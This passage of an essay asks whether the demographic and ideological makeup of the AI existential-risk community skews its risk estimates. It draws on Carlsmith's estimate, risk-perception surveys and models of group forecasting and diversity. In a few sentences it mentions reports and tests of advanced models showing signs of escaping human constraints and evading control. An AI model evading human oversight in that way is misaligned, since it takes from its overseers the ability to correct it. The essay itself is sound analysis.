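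Nobody can calculate 40% from these considerations. A lawyer who had spent her career on asbestos claims would know how long companies can keep selling a product after learning that it kills people. She might reasonably say 70%, which would make the total about 9%. A diplomat who had helped negotiate the weather treaty might say 20%, which would make it under 3%. Both would be outsiders to the community, correcting what they saw as naivety about institutions.

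Carlsmith's estimate supports the first premise, but it also shows why nobody can infer the direction of a bias from who is in the group. A forecaster who found the lawyer and the diplomat equally convincing would average their answers, get 45%, and arrive at an overall estimate just below 6%, close to Carlsmith's original figure. She would still have learned that one judgement about institutions can change the estimate more than threefold.

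Values can change it even more. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and the AI researcher Richard Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession" by machines. Someone with such views might put the sixth figure at 20%, which would lower the total to about 1% even if they expected the same events as Carlsmith.

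### Do members share the assumptions that matter?

The second premise is true of the community's general outlook, but it is less clear that members agree on the assumptions behind their estimates. One of Carlsmith's reviewers expected governments and companies to respond so incompetently that he put the total probability of existential catastrophe above 77%. He and Carlsmith moved in the same circles and had read much of the same literature, yet their estimates differed by a factor of 15.

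Members also argue about the method. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when one could equally list what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Multiplying the probabilities in the first list tends to produce a small risk, while doing the same with the second tends to produce a small chance of safety. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing biases readers towards estimates that are too low.

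This is the kind of criticism Longino asks for, and it came from inside the community. But both reviewers wanted a higher estimate. If the people most willing to criticise an estimate mostly think it is too low, its author will hear arguments for raising it more often than arguments for lowering it.

Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach an ideal type, a simplified model that individual writers fit more or less closely, and they say their criticisms apply to a publication only to the extent that it relies on the approach. Carlsmith's first five estimates do not depend on total utilitarianism, and for the sixth he invites readers to use whatever definition of catastrophe they like.

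The evidence for the third premise, that members think alike partly because of who they are, is thin. Cremer and Kemp report a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were male. But hardly any men are transhumanists, so being male can't explain much by itself. Page and Sutton resemble the people who worry about AI in sex, profession and education, but draw the opposite conclusion about whether human extinction would matter.

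Background might affect particular steps of the estimate. People whom institutions have served well may trust them to respond in time, which would lower the fifth figure. People who have made their living from technology may think it unstoppable, which would raise the first two. Both effects are plausible, and they would push the overall estimate in opposite directions.

As for the fourth premise, many outsiders dispute the community's assumptions, but few do so in a form a forecaster could use. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously develops the case against taking the risk seriously, with a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon among the exceptions. Critics have mostly made the case in newspapers, interviews and talks. The community may be partly responsible, if it funds work on only one side of the question.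 A forecaster who wanted to take account of the critics would often struggle to tell which of the six figures they reject.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Much of the public argument has been about motives instead. In 2023 thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of advanced AI, including one that called for a pause. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some critics accused well-known signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called one letter "openly regulatory interference". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the story of superintelligence comes from "particular corridors of power" rather than from scientific consensus, since the people who tell it most loudly are building the systems they warn about.

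The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is no evidence about molecules, but chemists later tested the structure in other ways, so its origin doesn't count against it. Cremer and Kemp avoid the fallacy because they say that an unrepresentative view may be correct, and object only to relying on it alone.

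The origin of a belief matters when people would hold it whether or not it was true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is useless even in a room that happens to be at 20 degrees. In an invented example, Anna thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be high or low. She believes that a group of experts would call it high 80% of the time if it is high, and 40% of the time if it is low. When they call it high, the odds become two to one, so she raises her probability that it is high from 50% to 67%.

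Anna then learns that the group recruits only people who are already worried, and decides that they would have called the risk high 80% of the time whether it was high or low. Their opinion is no longer evidence either way, so she should go back to 50%. She has no reason to go below that, because facts about recruitment are not evidence that the risk is low.

An argument from origins can do little more than cancel the support that an estimate gets from the authority of the people who give it. It doesn't affect reasons that readers can examine for themselves, and Carlsmith published his. Still, origins matter more here than in chemistry. Researchers can test parts of the case for AI risk by experiment, but they have nothing like Kekulé's later tests for the whole case, so people rely heavily on trust in whoever made the estimate.

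Whether engineers can control the goals of an AI system does not depend on what the first transhumanists thought about breeding, so the history that Gebru and Torres tell does not settle it. Statisticians likewise still use correlation, although Francis Galton, who introduced the idea, also founded eugenics. The history is more relevant to the kind of future that people should want and whom they imagine living in it.

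Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres's real objection is to analytic moral philosophy. Torres criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, for arguing that we should let one person be tortured to spare an unimaginably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Moral philosophers discuss such cases all the time, so an interest in them is not a sign of a sinister movement. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but Cremer and Kemp complain that analytic moral philosophers dominate the top of existential-risk research, and they would see it more as confirmation of their complaint.

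The origins of sceptics' beliefs can also be suspect. An executive who expects to make a fortune from AI has an obvious motive to believe that it is safe. If he says instead that it might kill everyone, we cannot tell from his job whether he is trying to make his product sound powerful or saying what he believes in spite of his interests.

### Specialists and the people they affect

Defenders of the field can also reply that it is specialised, which is not the same as being biased. Cancer researchers care unusually strongly about cancer, and nobody complains that this makes them unrepresentative. Few people care intensely about the very long-term future, and those who do have gathered in one small field, while people with other values run nearly all the hospitals, aid agencies and government departments. If each group concentrates on what it cares about most, each may do better by its own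 standards than if all of them were spread evenly over everything.

This is a good answer to complaints about the choice of risks. It is weaker when the specialists recommend policies for everyone. In a 2019 paper Bostrom considered what a government might have to do if a new technology let almost anyone destroy a city. One possibility was that every citizen would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones monitored by officials. Bostrom was exploring a hypothetical danger, but the people who would have to wear the tags have as much at stake as any specialist. One can answer that democracies consult many interests before they pass such a law. But Cremer and Kemp give examples of governments that used an emergency to avoid doing so, as the US did with surveillance after the attacks of 2001.

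The reply does little to settle whether the community's probability estimates are reliable. Cardiologists know more than other people about how likely a patient is to have a heart attack, largely because they see what happens to their patients. Specialists in AI catastrophe have no comparable outcomes to observe. They have thought about the subject longer than anyone else, which has some value, but they have not had the corrections that would make their judgement reliable.

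### Why the worry has spread

In 2016, Crawford could describe the people worried about superintelligence as a small and uniform group. That is much less true now. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, now share that worry. Jacobin, a socialist magazine critical of Silicon Valley, introduced its 2024 article on the subject by warning that some of the world's richest men may be deciding humanity's fate. In November 2026, Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

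Party theorists in Beijing do not depend on Coefficient Giving for grants, and they are unlikely to be total utilitarians. If the worry could convince only people with the community's outlook, we would not expect it to convince these theorists. The worry also predates the community. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both warned that people might lose control of intelligent machines, decades before effective altruism began.

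Some of the spread is plainly diffusion, though, in which people pick up a belief from one another without new evidence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport, a computer scientist, describes how several Anthropic employees remarked online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. By the next day, their remarks were a huge news story. Newport said he disagreed with them, but many readers will have just become more worried.

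The Qiushi essay falls somewhere between diffusion and independent confirmation. Much of the public evidence that models evade human control comes from tests by Western companies and research groups, and its writers had probably read about the same tests as everyone else. They may also have had their own reasons to stress the danger, since a government can use it to justify tighter control of its technology companies. The essay still has some value as evidence, just as a second doctor's opinion on the same X-ray does, especially if she trained at a different hospital and does not much like the first doctor.

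Agreement between independent sources is the strongest evidence on the question they both addressed. Qiushi and the 2023 letters both warned that AI could threaten human survival, and a person could give that warning whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. The spread of concern is therefore some evidence that the danger is more than one social group's preoccupation, but hardly any evidence for a particular probability.

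## Whether other groups judge the risk of AI differently

If who belongs to the AI existential-risk community affects its estimates, people with other backgrounds should judge the danger differently. Researchers have surveyed men and women of different races about other hazards for decades, and pollsters now ask about AI too. The groups do differ, but most of these surveys measure worry, which is a poor guide to the probability people would give.

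### White men and everyday hazards

The best-known result comes from telephone interviews with 1,512 Americans in the winter of 1992–93. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports how the interviewees rated the health risk from 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, smoking, suntanning and air travel, on a scale from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). White men's ratings averaged 2.8, white women's and non-white men's 3.1, and non-white women's 3.3. Psychologists call white men's lower ratings the white male effect. White women rated every hazard higher than white men did, while non-white men and women differed significantly only on stress.

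The effect is consistent but modest. Whether someone is a white man accounts for about 11% of the variation in people's average ratings, and differences in education, income and politics explain little of the gap. Only 214 people in the sample were not white, 15 of them Asian, so the study provides little evidence about differences among minorities. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* reports that in a later survey, Asian men judged some risks much as white men did.

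Most white men did not stand out either. Flynn and colleagues set aside the 246 white men with the lowest ratings, out of 616, and the other white men then had the same average as the rest of the sample. They had picked the number 246 to produce this match, so the match itself proves nothing. (A follow-up, *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, puts the share of white men responsible for the effect at 30%, while 246 is 40%.) But the 246 also differed from everyone else in their circumstances and opinions:

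| | The 246 white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Have a college degree | 42.7% | 26.3% |
| Are politically conservative | 48.0% | 33.2% |
| Trust government and industry to manage the risks of technology | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Think society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| Think future generations can take care of themselves when facing risks from today's technologies | 64.2% | 46.9% |

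Some earlier writers explained the gap between men and women by biology or upbringing, suggesting that women worry more about health because they give birth and learn to look after others. Biology should affect non-white women too, yet they differed little from non-white men. Others explained the gap by saying that women knew less about science. Flynn and colleagues counter with a survey in which female physical scientists rated nuclear risks higher than male physical scientists did. These women almost certainly understood the technology, though they may have differed from the men in specialty or seniority.

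Flynn and colleagues suspected that power explained the effect. White men run many of the industries that create risks and get more of the benefits, while women and non-white men are more exposed to harm and have less control over it. Their survey could not test this. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* looks for another explanation and points out that the unworried men tend to hold anti-egalitarian views. If power is the explanation, a research group that wanted to counter the effect would need to recruit people who lack power, but if values are, an egalitarian white man would do just as well. Johnson notes that four studies have found white men, or some of them, to be unusual, but that the studies differ in the size of the effect and in what they measured.

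Members of the AI existential-risk community resemble the 246 men in race, sex and education but hold nearly opposite opinions. Most effective altruists lean left, and many chose their careers because they think future generations need protecting. More than 60% of the alignment researchers who answered a 2024 survey, described in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The white male effect therefore can't simply be assumed to apply to them. It gives even less support to critics who think that white men have exaggerated the danger from AI, because white men in the older surveys played dangers down.

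### Who was right about radon

Higher ratings are not always more accurate. Most of the 25 hazards can now be checked against good evidence about how much harm they do. Radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, is the second biggest cause of lung cancer in the United States. Women rated it 2.7 on average and men 2.5, so women were probably closer to the truth. Women also rated computer screens higher, at 2.6 compared with 2.4 for men, but there men were closer, since nobody has shown that screens cause serious disease.

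Both men and women rated radon and computer screens as almost equally dangerous, a much bigger error than the difference between the sexes. Someone who rates every hazard a little higher than her neighbour does is more cautious, but no better at telling a serious hazard from a harmless one. An AI forecaster needs to make that distinction, and people who differ only in general caution can't help her make it.

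### Men, women and generative AI

The gender gap also appears in attitudes to AI. In November 2023, Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and colleagues asked about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada whether the risks of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) outweigh its benefits. They published the results in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. On a scale from one to ten, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to NDTV. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so women, on average, also leaned towards thinking the benefits were at least as great as the risks.

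The survey was mostly about work. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found that women were more sceptical than men of AI's economic benefits and more likely to mention risks such as job losses. Caltech, where one of the researchers works, says that differences in exposure to AI and in attitudes to risk help explain the gap. The researchers measured attitudes to risk with questions about lotteries, treating people who preferred a safer prize to a gamble as more cautious.

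They also ran an experiment in which participants read about an employer considering generative AI (The Brighter Side of News, *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*). Some were told that it was certain to create more jobs than it destroyed, and others that the chance of this was lower, down to 30%. Support for using AI fell as the chance fell, and it fell more among women. When the gain in jobs was certain, the gap between women and men closed. Northeastern University (2026) therefore describes women as more sceptical only when the economic outcome is uncertain.

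This is good evidence about how people respond to a gamble with jobs, but it does not measure how likely women think human extinction is. The experiment also gives a reason not to infer this from their answers, since women liked the gamble less even when everyone had read the same 30% chance. Suppose a man and a woman both think that a new AI system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and will otherwise cure many diseases. If she is more averse to risk, she may want to ban it while he wants to release it. Adding her to the group would then change its advice but not its risk estimate.

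Exposure is different because it can give people evidence. A clerk whose employer has already replaced half her department with AI may know more than an engineer about how fast companies will adopt it. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* finds that in most of the countries studied, women are more likely than men to see generative AI as a threat to their job, but this finding too is about jobs rather than existential risk.

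Even if Magistro's gap did carry over to extinction, changing the balance of men and women would not change the average much. If members answered like the public, a group with four men for each woman would average 4.48 on Magistro's ten-point scale, and a group with equal numbers would average 4.63, a difference of 0.15. Carlsmith and his pessimistic reviewer, both men from the same circles, disagreed by far more.

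### How worried people are about extinction

When asked directly about human survival in September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to it, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

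At first sight, AI researchers are far less worried. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered the question, only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article for the research programme Responsible AI UK, Karanam calls the result a corrective to media hype.

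The 73% and the 3.4% come from surveys that asked different questions, so they don't show that the public is over twenty times as worried as the experts. A person can be concerned about many things but can name only one as the worst. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median in the large 2023 survey, could sensibly worry most about misinformation because it is already happening. The public would probably rank its worries in a similar way. When Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their fears, losing jobs to AI was the most common in every state, at 64% nationally. Quinnipiac's adviser on the poll also said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

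The result also depends on the categories, because O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted worries about aligning and controlling AI (4.0%) and about humans losing their power to act (1.0%). All three categories together would come to at most about 8%. Only 7.6% of the people invited took part, and the answers are more than two years old, which is a long time in AI. Still, they are useful evidence of what people in the field but outside the AI existential-risk community were thinking about.

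O'Donovan and colleagues expected, partly from Sandra Harding's work on standpoints, that marginalised researchers would have different priorities. Women made up 18% of their sample, and 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men. This fits their prediction and supports Kate Crawford's suggestion that background affects which harms people notice. It is the only gender difference they report in these answers. It concerns priorities, so a woman who named bias may have given extinction the same probability as a male colleague did.

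Beliefs about the technology made more difference to worry about extinction. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. This is what Longino would expect, and it suggests that a forecasting group short of sceptics would gain more from recruiting people who doubt that such systems are coming than from recruiting women who share the existing members' view.

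### Other missing groups

The AI existential-risk community contains few people on the political right, so it is unrepresentative in its politics as well as in gender and race. In September 2026, 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats and 45% of independents, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The question covered AI risks in general, but if views on extinction risk follow the same pattern, recruiting Republicans in proportion to their numbers would make the community less worried.

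People in some countries outside the West may also worry less about AI. Surveys from more than 30 countries, collected by Stanford HAI (2026), show that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and trust their own governments most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A randomly chosen Southeast Asian is therefore likely to be keener on AI than a randomly chosen American. This complicates the assumption, common among critics who call for more voices from outside the West, that these people would share their doubts about AI companies, although many would.

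A more representative community might therefore become more or less worried, depending on whom it adds. Research groups also do not recruit at random. A woman who applies for a job in AI safety has usually read the same books as the men who apply, and may be at least as worried as they are.

AE Studio's survey is one of the few sources on how women in alignment research differ from their male colleagues. About 125 alignment researchers answered it, mostly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The women were slightly less likely to think of alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want researchers from other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that alignment research requires a background in a subject such as computer science or physics. AE Studio concludes that the field should try to recruit more women,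 because their views differ on basic questions.

However, the sample contained only about a dozen women. If half of them agreed with some statement, the true share among women in the field could easily be from about 20% to 80%. In addition, the differences AE Studio reports are about how to do the research, and a person can want more psychologists in the field without thinking the danger is higher or lower.

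The same survey found that most of the alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years but thought that most of their colleagues did. Effective altruists similarly overestimated how promising other effective altruists considered work on AI risk. A newcomer who defers to what she takes to be the common view may therefore end up more alarmed than the people she is deferring to. A community could correct these misperceptions without recruiting anybody, by asking its members what they think and publishing the answers.

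### Company staff and the public

The widest gap is between people who build AI and people who don't. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

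In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore trace the disagreement mainly to beliefs about what AI will be able to do, rather than about its effects. Part of the disagreement probably comes from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. But staff also have a financial interest in AI's success, and people who expect less from AI are less likely to apply to work at Anthropic.

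These questions did not cover extinction either, but they bear on the first step of Carlsmith's calculation, whether people will be able to build very capable AI systems. A hypothetical American who expects slower progress than Carlsmith did might give that step 40% instead of his 65%. If she changed nothing else, the total would fall from 5% to about 3%. If she also trusted governments and companies less than he does, and raised the chance that they fail to contain the damage from 40% to 60%, her total would return to about 5%.

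She and Carlsmith give the same total, so a poll that asked only for that number would not show that they disagree about two of the six steps. His community has reason to treat the two disagreements differently. Progress since 2021 has counted against her first figure, so Carlsmith should not lower his to match it. Her second figure may come from years of watching her employer or her local government deal with smaller failures, and he would have to ask her about those before deciding whether to change his own.

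## When diversity makes a group's estimates more accurate

Forecasters who disagree can also average their estimates without settling the argument. This works better than one might expect, and fairly simple mathematics shows when differences between people make the average more accurate. Advocates of diverse groups often cite this mathematics but leave out its conditions.

### The diversity prediction theorem

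Suppose several people estimate a quantity, and we take the average of their estimates. The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page call the following result the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures how much people differ. If sᵢ is each person's estimate, c the average of the n estimates and θ the true value, then

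(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

The proof splits each person's error into the difference between her estimate and the group's average and the difference between that average and the truth, then squares the errors and averages them. The cross terms cancel because the differences from the group's average add up to zero. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that this is a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

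When people forecast an event, the true value is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that three people give an event probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, and it happens:

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.960 | 0.014 |
| 0.10 | 0.810 | 0.002 |
| 0.30 | 0.490 | 0.026 |
| Average: 0.14 | Average: 0.753 | Average: 0.014 |

The average forecast has a squared error of 0.86², or 0.740, which is 0.753 − 0.014 after rounding.

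Variance is never negative, so the error of the average forecast is never larger than the members' average error. That is a good reason to pool forecasts, but the average can still do worse than the best member, who here said 0.30 and had an error of only 0.490. The differences between these three people's forecasts also reduced the error only a little, because all three were far too low.

Becoming more diverse can increase a group's error, because somebody who changes her estimate usually changes both the average squared error and the variance on the right of the equation. Suppose that all three people say 0.10 and the event happens. Their variance is zero and the error of their average is 0.81. If one of them had said 0.01 instead, the variance would have risen to 0.002 and the average squared error to 0.867, so the group's forecast of 0.07 would have had an error of 0.865. If the event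 had not happened, the same change would have reduced the group's error from 0.010 to 0.005.

Romaniega points out that Page makes this mistake in a lecture, when he explains the madness of crowds by saying that a large collective error requires little diversity. In Romaniega's counterexample, the variance more than triples, yet the squared error of the average becomes over forty times as large. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he writes that it makes no sense to pick the most diverse group of forecasters available, because their forecasts can be very far apart only if many of them are very wrong.

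Adding a sceptic to a group of worried AI forecasters would make the group more diverse, and so would adding a worried person to a group of sceptics. Neither group could use the theorem to check whether its estimate had improved, because the calculation requires the true value.

### Errors that people share

A better argument for recruiting people who differ is that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n judges is right on average over many questions, but misses on any one question by a random amount with variance σ². If their errors are independent, they tend to cancel, and the average of the judges' estimates has an error variance of only σ²/n. But judges who have read the same papers will often err in the same direction.

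Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ. It is 0 if one judge's errors have no linear relationship to another's, and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. When every pair of judges has the same correlation, the variance of their average is

σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

As the group grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second grows towards ρ. The variance never falls below ρσ², however many judges the group adds.

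The average of a hundred judges with a correlation of 0.6 has a variance of 0.604σ², about the same as the average of 1.7 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred judges are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones. Even two judges with a correlation of 0.2 do slightly better than a hundred with a correlation of 0.6.

This is the strongest formal case for recruiting people whose errors differ, and newcomers can help even if they are worse forecasters than the existing members. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a variance of 1, and a newcomer's errors are independent of hers but typically twice as large, with a variance of 4. A plain average of their estimates has a variance of 1.25, so she would do better alone. But if the group gives her estimate four times the weight of his, the variance falls to 0.8, which is lower than either forecaster's alone. To choose those weights,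 though, someone has to know how accurate each forecaster is.

Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. Suppose the right estimate, given the evidence, is 10%, but everyone in a group is biased five points upward because they all learned the subject from the same book. Each person also makes an independent error of about five points in either direction. Averaging a hundred of their estimates reduces the independent error to about half a point but leaves the shared bias, so the group's average will be close to 15%. Asking another thousand people who have read the book will bring the average even closer to 15%.

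Recruiting people with a different bias may help. If a group's estimates are five points too high on average, and people whose estimates are five points too low replace a fifth of its members, the average bias falls to three points. If the replacements' estimates are ten points too high, it rises to six. The newcomers differ from the old members in both cases, and a group that doesn't know the right answer can't easily tell which kind it has recruited.

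### Does diversity trump ability?

Members of a group can also improve on one another's ideas. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated this with a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver searches for a high value using a rule made of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead, then four steps ahead, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of the three checks finds one. In a group, the solvers take turns, and each starts where the last one stopped.

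Ten solvers picked at random reached an average value of 94.5, while the ten that did best on their own reached 92.6. The best solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability" and offered a theorem to explain why. Page later made the business case for diversity in *Making the Difference*, and wrote in a 2007 book that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

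The theorem assumes the following:

- All the solvers agree on which of two answers is better, and none of them ever makes an answer worse.
- No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
- Whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, some other solver can move on from there.
- One solver is better on average than all the rest.

Hong and Page prove that, under these conditions, a large enough group of randomly drawn solvers will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best solvers from a larger draw.

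The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks this is much less impressive than it sounds. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she shows that the theorem is false as stated, because if two answers have the same value, solvers can switch between them forever without reaching a better one. The theorem is true if no two answers have the same value, but Thompson considers it trivial.

Each face of the die stands for one of six solvers, and each solver can be copied without limit. A random group picked by throwing the die fifty times will almost certainly contain all six solvers, who together always find the best answer. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the fifty best solvers will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the single best one, which do no better than one copy because they all get stuck in the same place. The theorem therefore compares the best solver plus everyone else with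 the best solver alone. Hiring real people is different, because an employer cannot clone applicants, and people who think alike can at least divide up the work.

Thompson's criticism of the simulation is less successful. She found that groups with the highest possible diversity did worse than typical random groups, and inferred that randomness explained the result. But she used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although both rules check the same distances. In later work described in *A feeling for the algorithm* (Stinson and Vlaad 2024), the philosopher Daniel Singer chose groups whose rules covered as many possibilities as they could, and these groups beat the random ones.

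Others have reproduced the result, but it depends on the type of problem. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) ran the simulation 1,000 times in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They also noticed that the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. In one run, all nine of the best rules contained the numbers 4 and 12, while in the next run none contained either. The solvers' success didn't carry over to new problems, whereas a real expert on livestock can judge next year's animals too. When they made the landscape smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values, success on one problem did carry over to others, and groups of top performers usually won.

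Groups of randomly chosen solvers again outperformed groups of experts when Grim and colleagues allowed a wider range of rules. An earlier version of the paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, reports that groups mixing experts with randomly chosen solvers did especially well if everyone searched at the same time. However, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

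For research on AI risk, the most important assumption is that everyone recognises a better answer when they see it. Engineers looking for holes in a safety plan come fairly close to meeting this assumption. One of them may miss a hole for months but see it at once when a colleague points it out, so the team has good reason to include people who search in different ways. However, a forecaster who raises her estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% after hearing a colleague's argument has no way to check whether the new estimate is more accurate.

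### Communities that agree too soon

Researchers also have to decide what to test, and if they all give up on an idea, nobody collects the evidence that might have changed their minds. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) studied this danger with a model from economics.

In a model Zollman studied, doctors choose between two treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses whichever treatment she currently thinks is better, shares her results with the colleagues she is connected to, and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. If the new treatment does badly by chance early on and everyone hears about it, they may all return to the old one and never discover their mistake. If the doctors are less well connected, some of them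 don't hear the bad results and keep using the new treatment. Zollman found that communities whose members know less about each other's results can be more reliable, though they take longer to reach a conclusion.

Something like this happened with stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they mostly blamed acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren overturned this view only in the 1980s.

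Zollman's doctors never try a treatment they believe is worse, they report their results honestly and, above all, they keep getting results. AI safety researchers choosing between two ways to detect deception in a model are in a similar position. Many of them read the same two websites, so they could well drop a good method too early. People who estimate the chance of extinction get no such results, so slower communication would not help them the way it helps Zollman's doctors. The benefit of slower communication also matters mainly for hard problems, since almost any community will discover a treatment that is much better than the old one.

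In *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, Jingyi Wu (2022) makes one change to this model, dividing the community into a dominant group, whose members ignore outsiders' results, and a marginalised group, whose members use everyone's results. The groups are otherwise identical. The marginalised group reaches the truth faster and more often than the dominant group, and more often even than people in a community where everyone uses everyone's results.

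This happens because the dominant group has less evidence and so takes longer to settle on one option. The marginalised group learns from that extra exploration as well as from its own. But the dominant group and the community as a whole both do worse than they would if the dominant group listened to the marginalised group.

Wu presents this as one possible explanation of why marginalised people sometimes have more accurate beliefs. It assumes that the marginalised group can see the dominant group's results, which it often can't. When Wu made people connect mostly with their own group, the marginalised group still reached the truth more often, but its speed depended on how many of the dominant group's results it could see.

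Marginalised groups have an advantage in the model because they hear more than other people do. In *Those Who Know Better*, Wu (2023) shows that scientists who read everybody's research but publish none of their own benefit in a similar way. An AI company that keeps its safety results secret would be an example. Each group learns best when it alone keeps secrets and worst when only the others do, so every group is tempted to keep secrets even though they would all learn more if everyone shared their results.

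### Mixed teams in practice

Models like these do not show whether men and women, or people of different races, make different mistakes. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in an experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers, 71% of them men. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of details found in a job application. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew.

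The female and minority engineers did not write less biased programs than the other engineers. But two men's errors were more likely to be correlated than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of programs written by men and women gave more accurate results than averaging those of programs written by men alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors have a correlation of 0.6 between two people of the same sex and 0.2 between a man and a woman. By the formula for correlated errors, the average estimate of 100 men would then be about as accurate as that of 1.7 independent forecasters. The equivalent number would be about 2.1 for 80 men and 20 women, and about 2.5 for 50 of each. The group of 80 men and 20 women could be nearly as accurate as the evenly split group without recruiting anyone, by averaging the men's and women's estimates separately and taking the midpoint of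 the two averages.

But Cowgill and colleagues found that faulty data, rather than the programmers, caused most of the bias. They gave some engineers data in which certain kinds of people were missing, as they often are in real life, and gave others data without this gap. A simple reminder that algorithms can be biased made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing random error. For AI forecasters, the equivalent of faulty data might be a shared reading list that leaves out a whole kind of evidence.

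Mixed groups may also discuss things better. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) reviews research on how groups share information. People in socially similar groups tend to assume that the others already know what they know, so they don't mention it, and they feel more pressure to agree. People in mixed groups expect disagreement and prepare for it. These benefits are most likely in complex and uncertain tasks, such as forecasting AI risk, and in organisations where people feel free to object. Hong and Page warn that mixed groups also often have more conflict and less trust.

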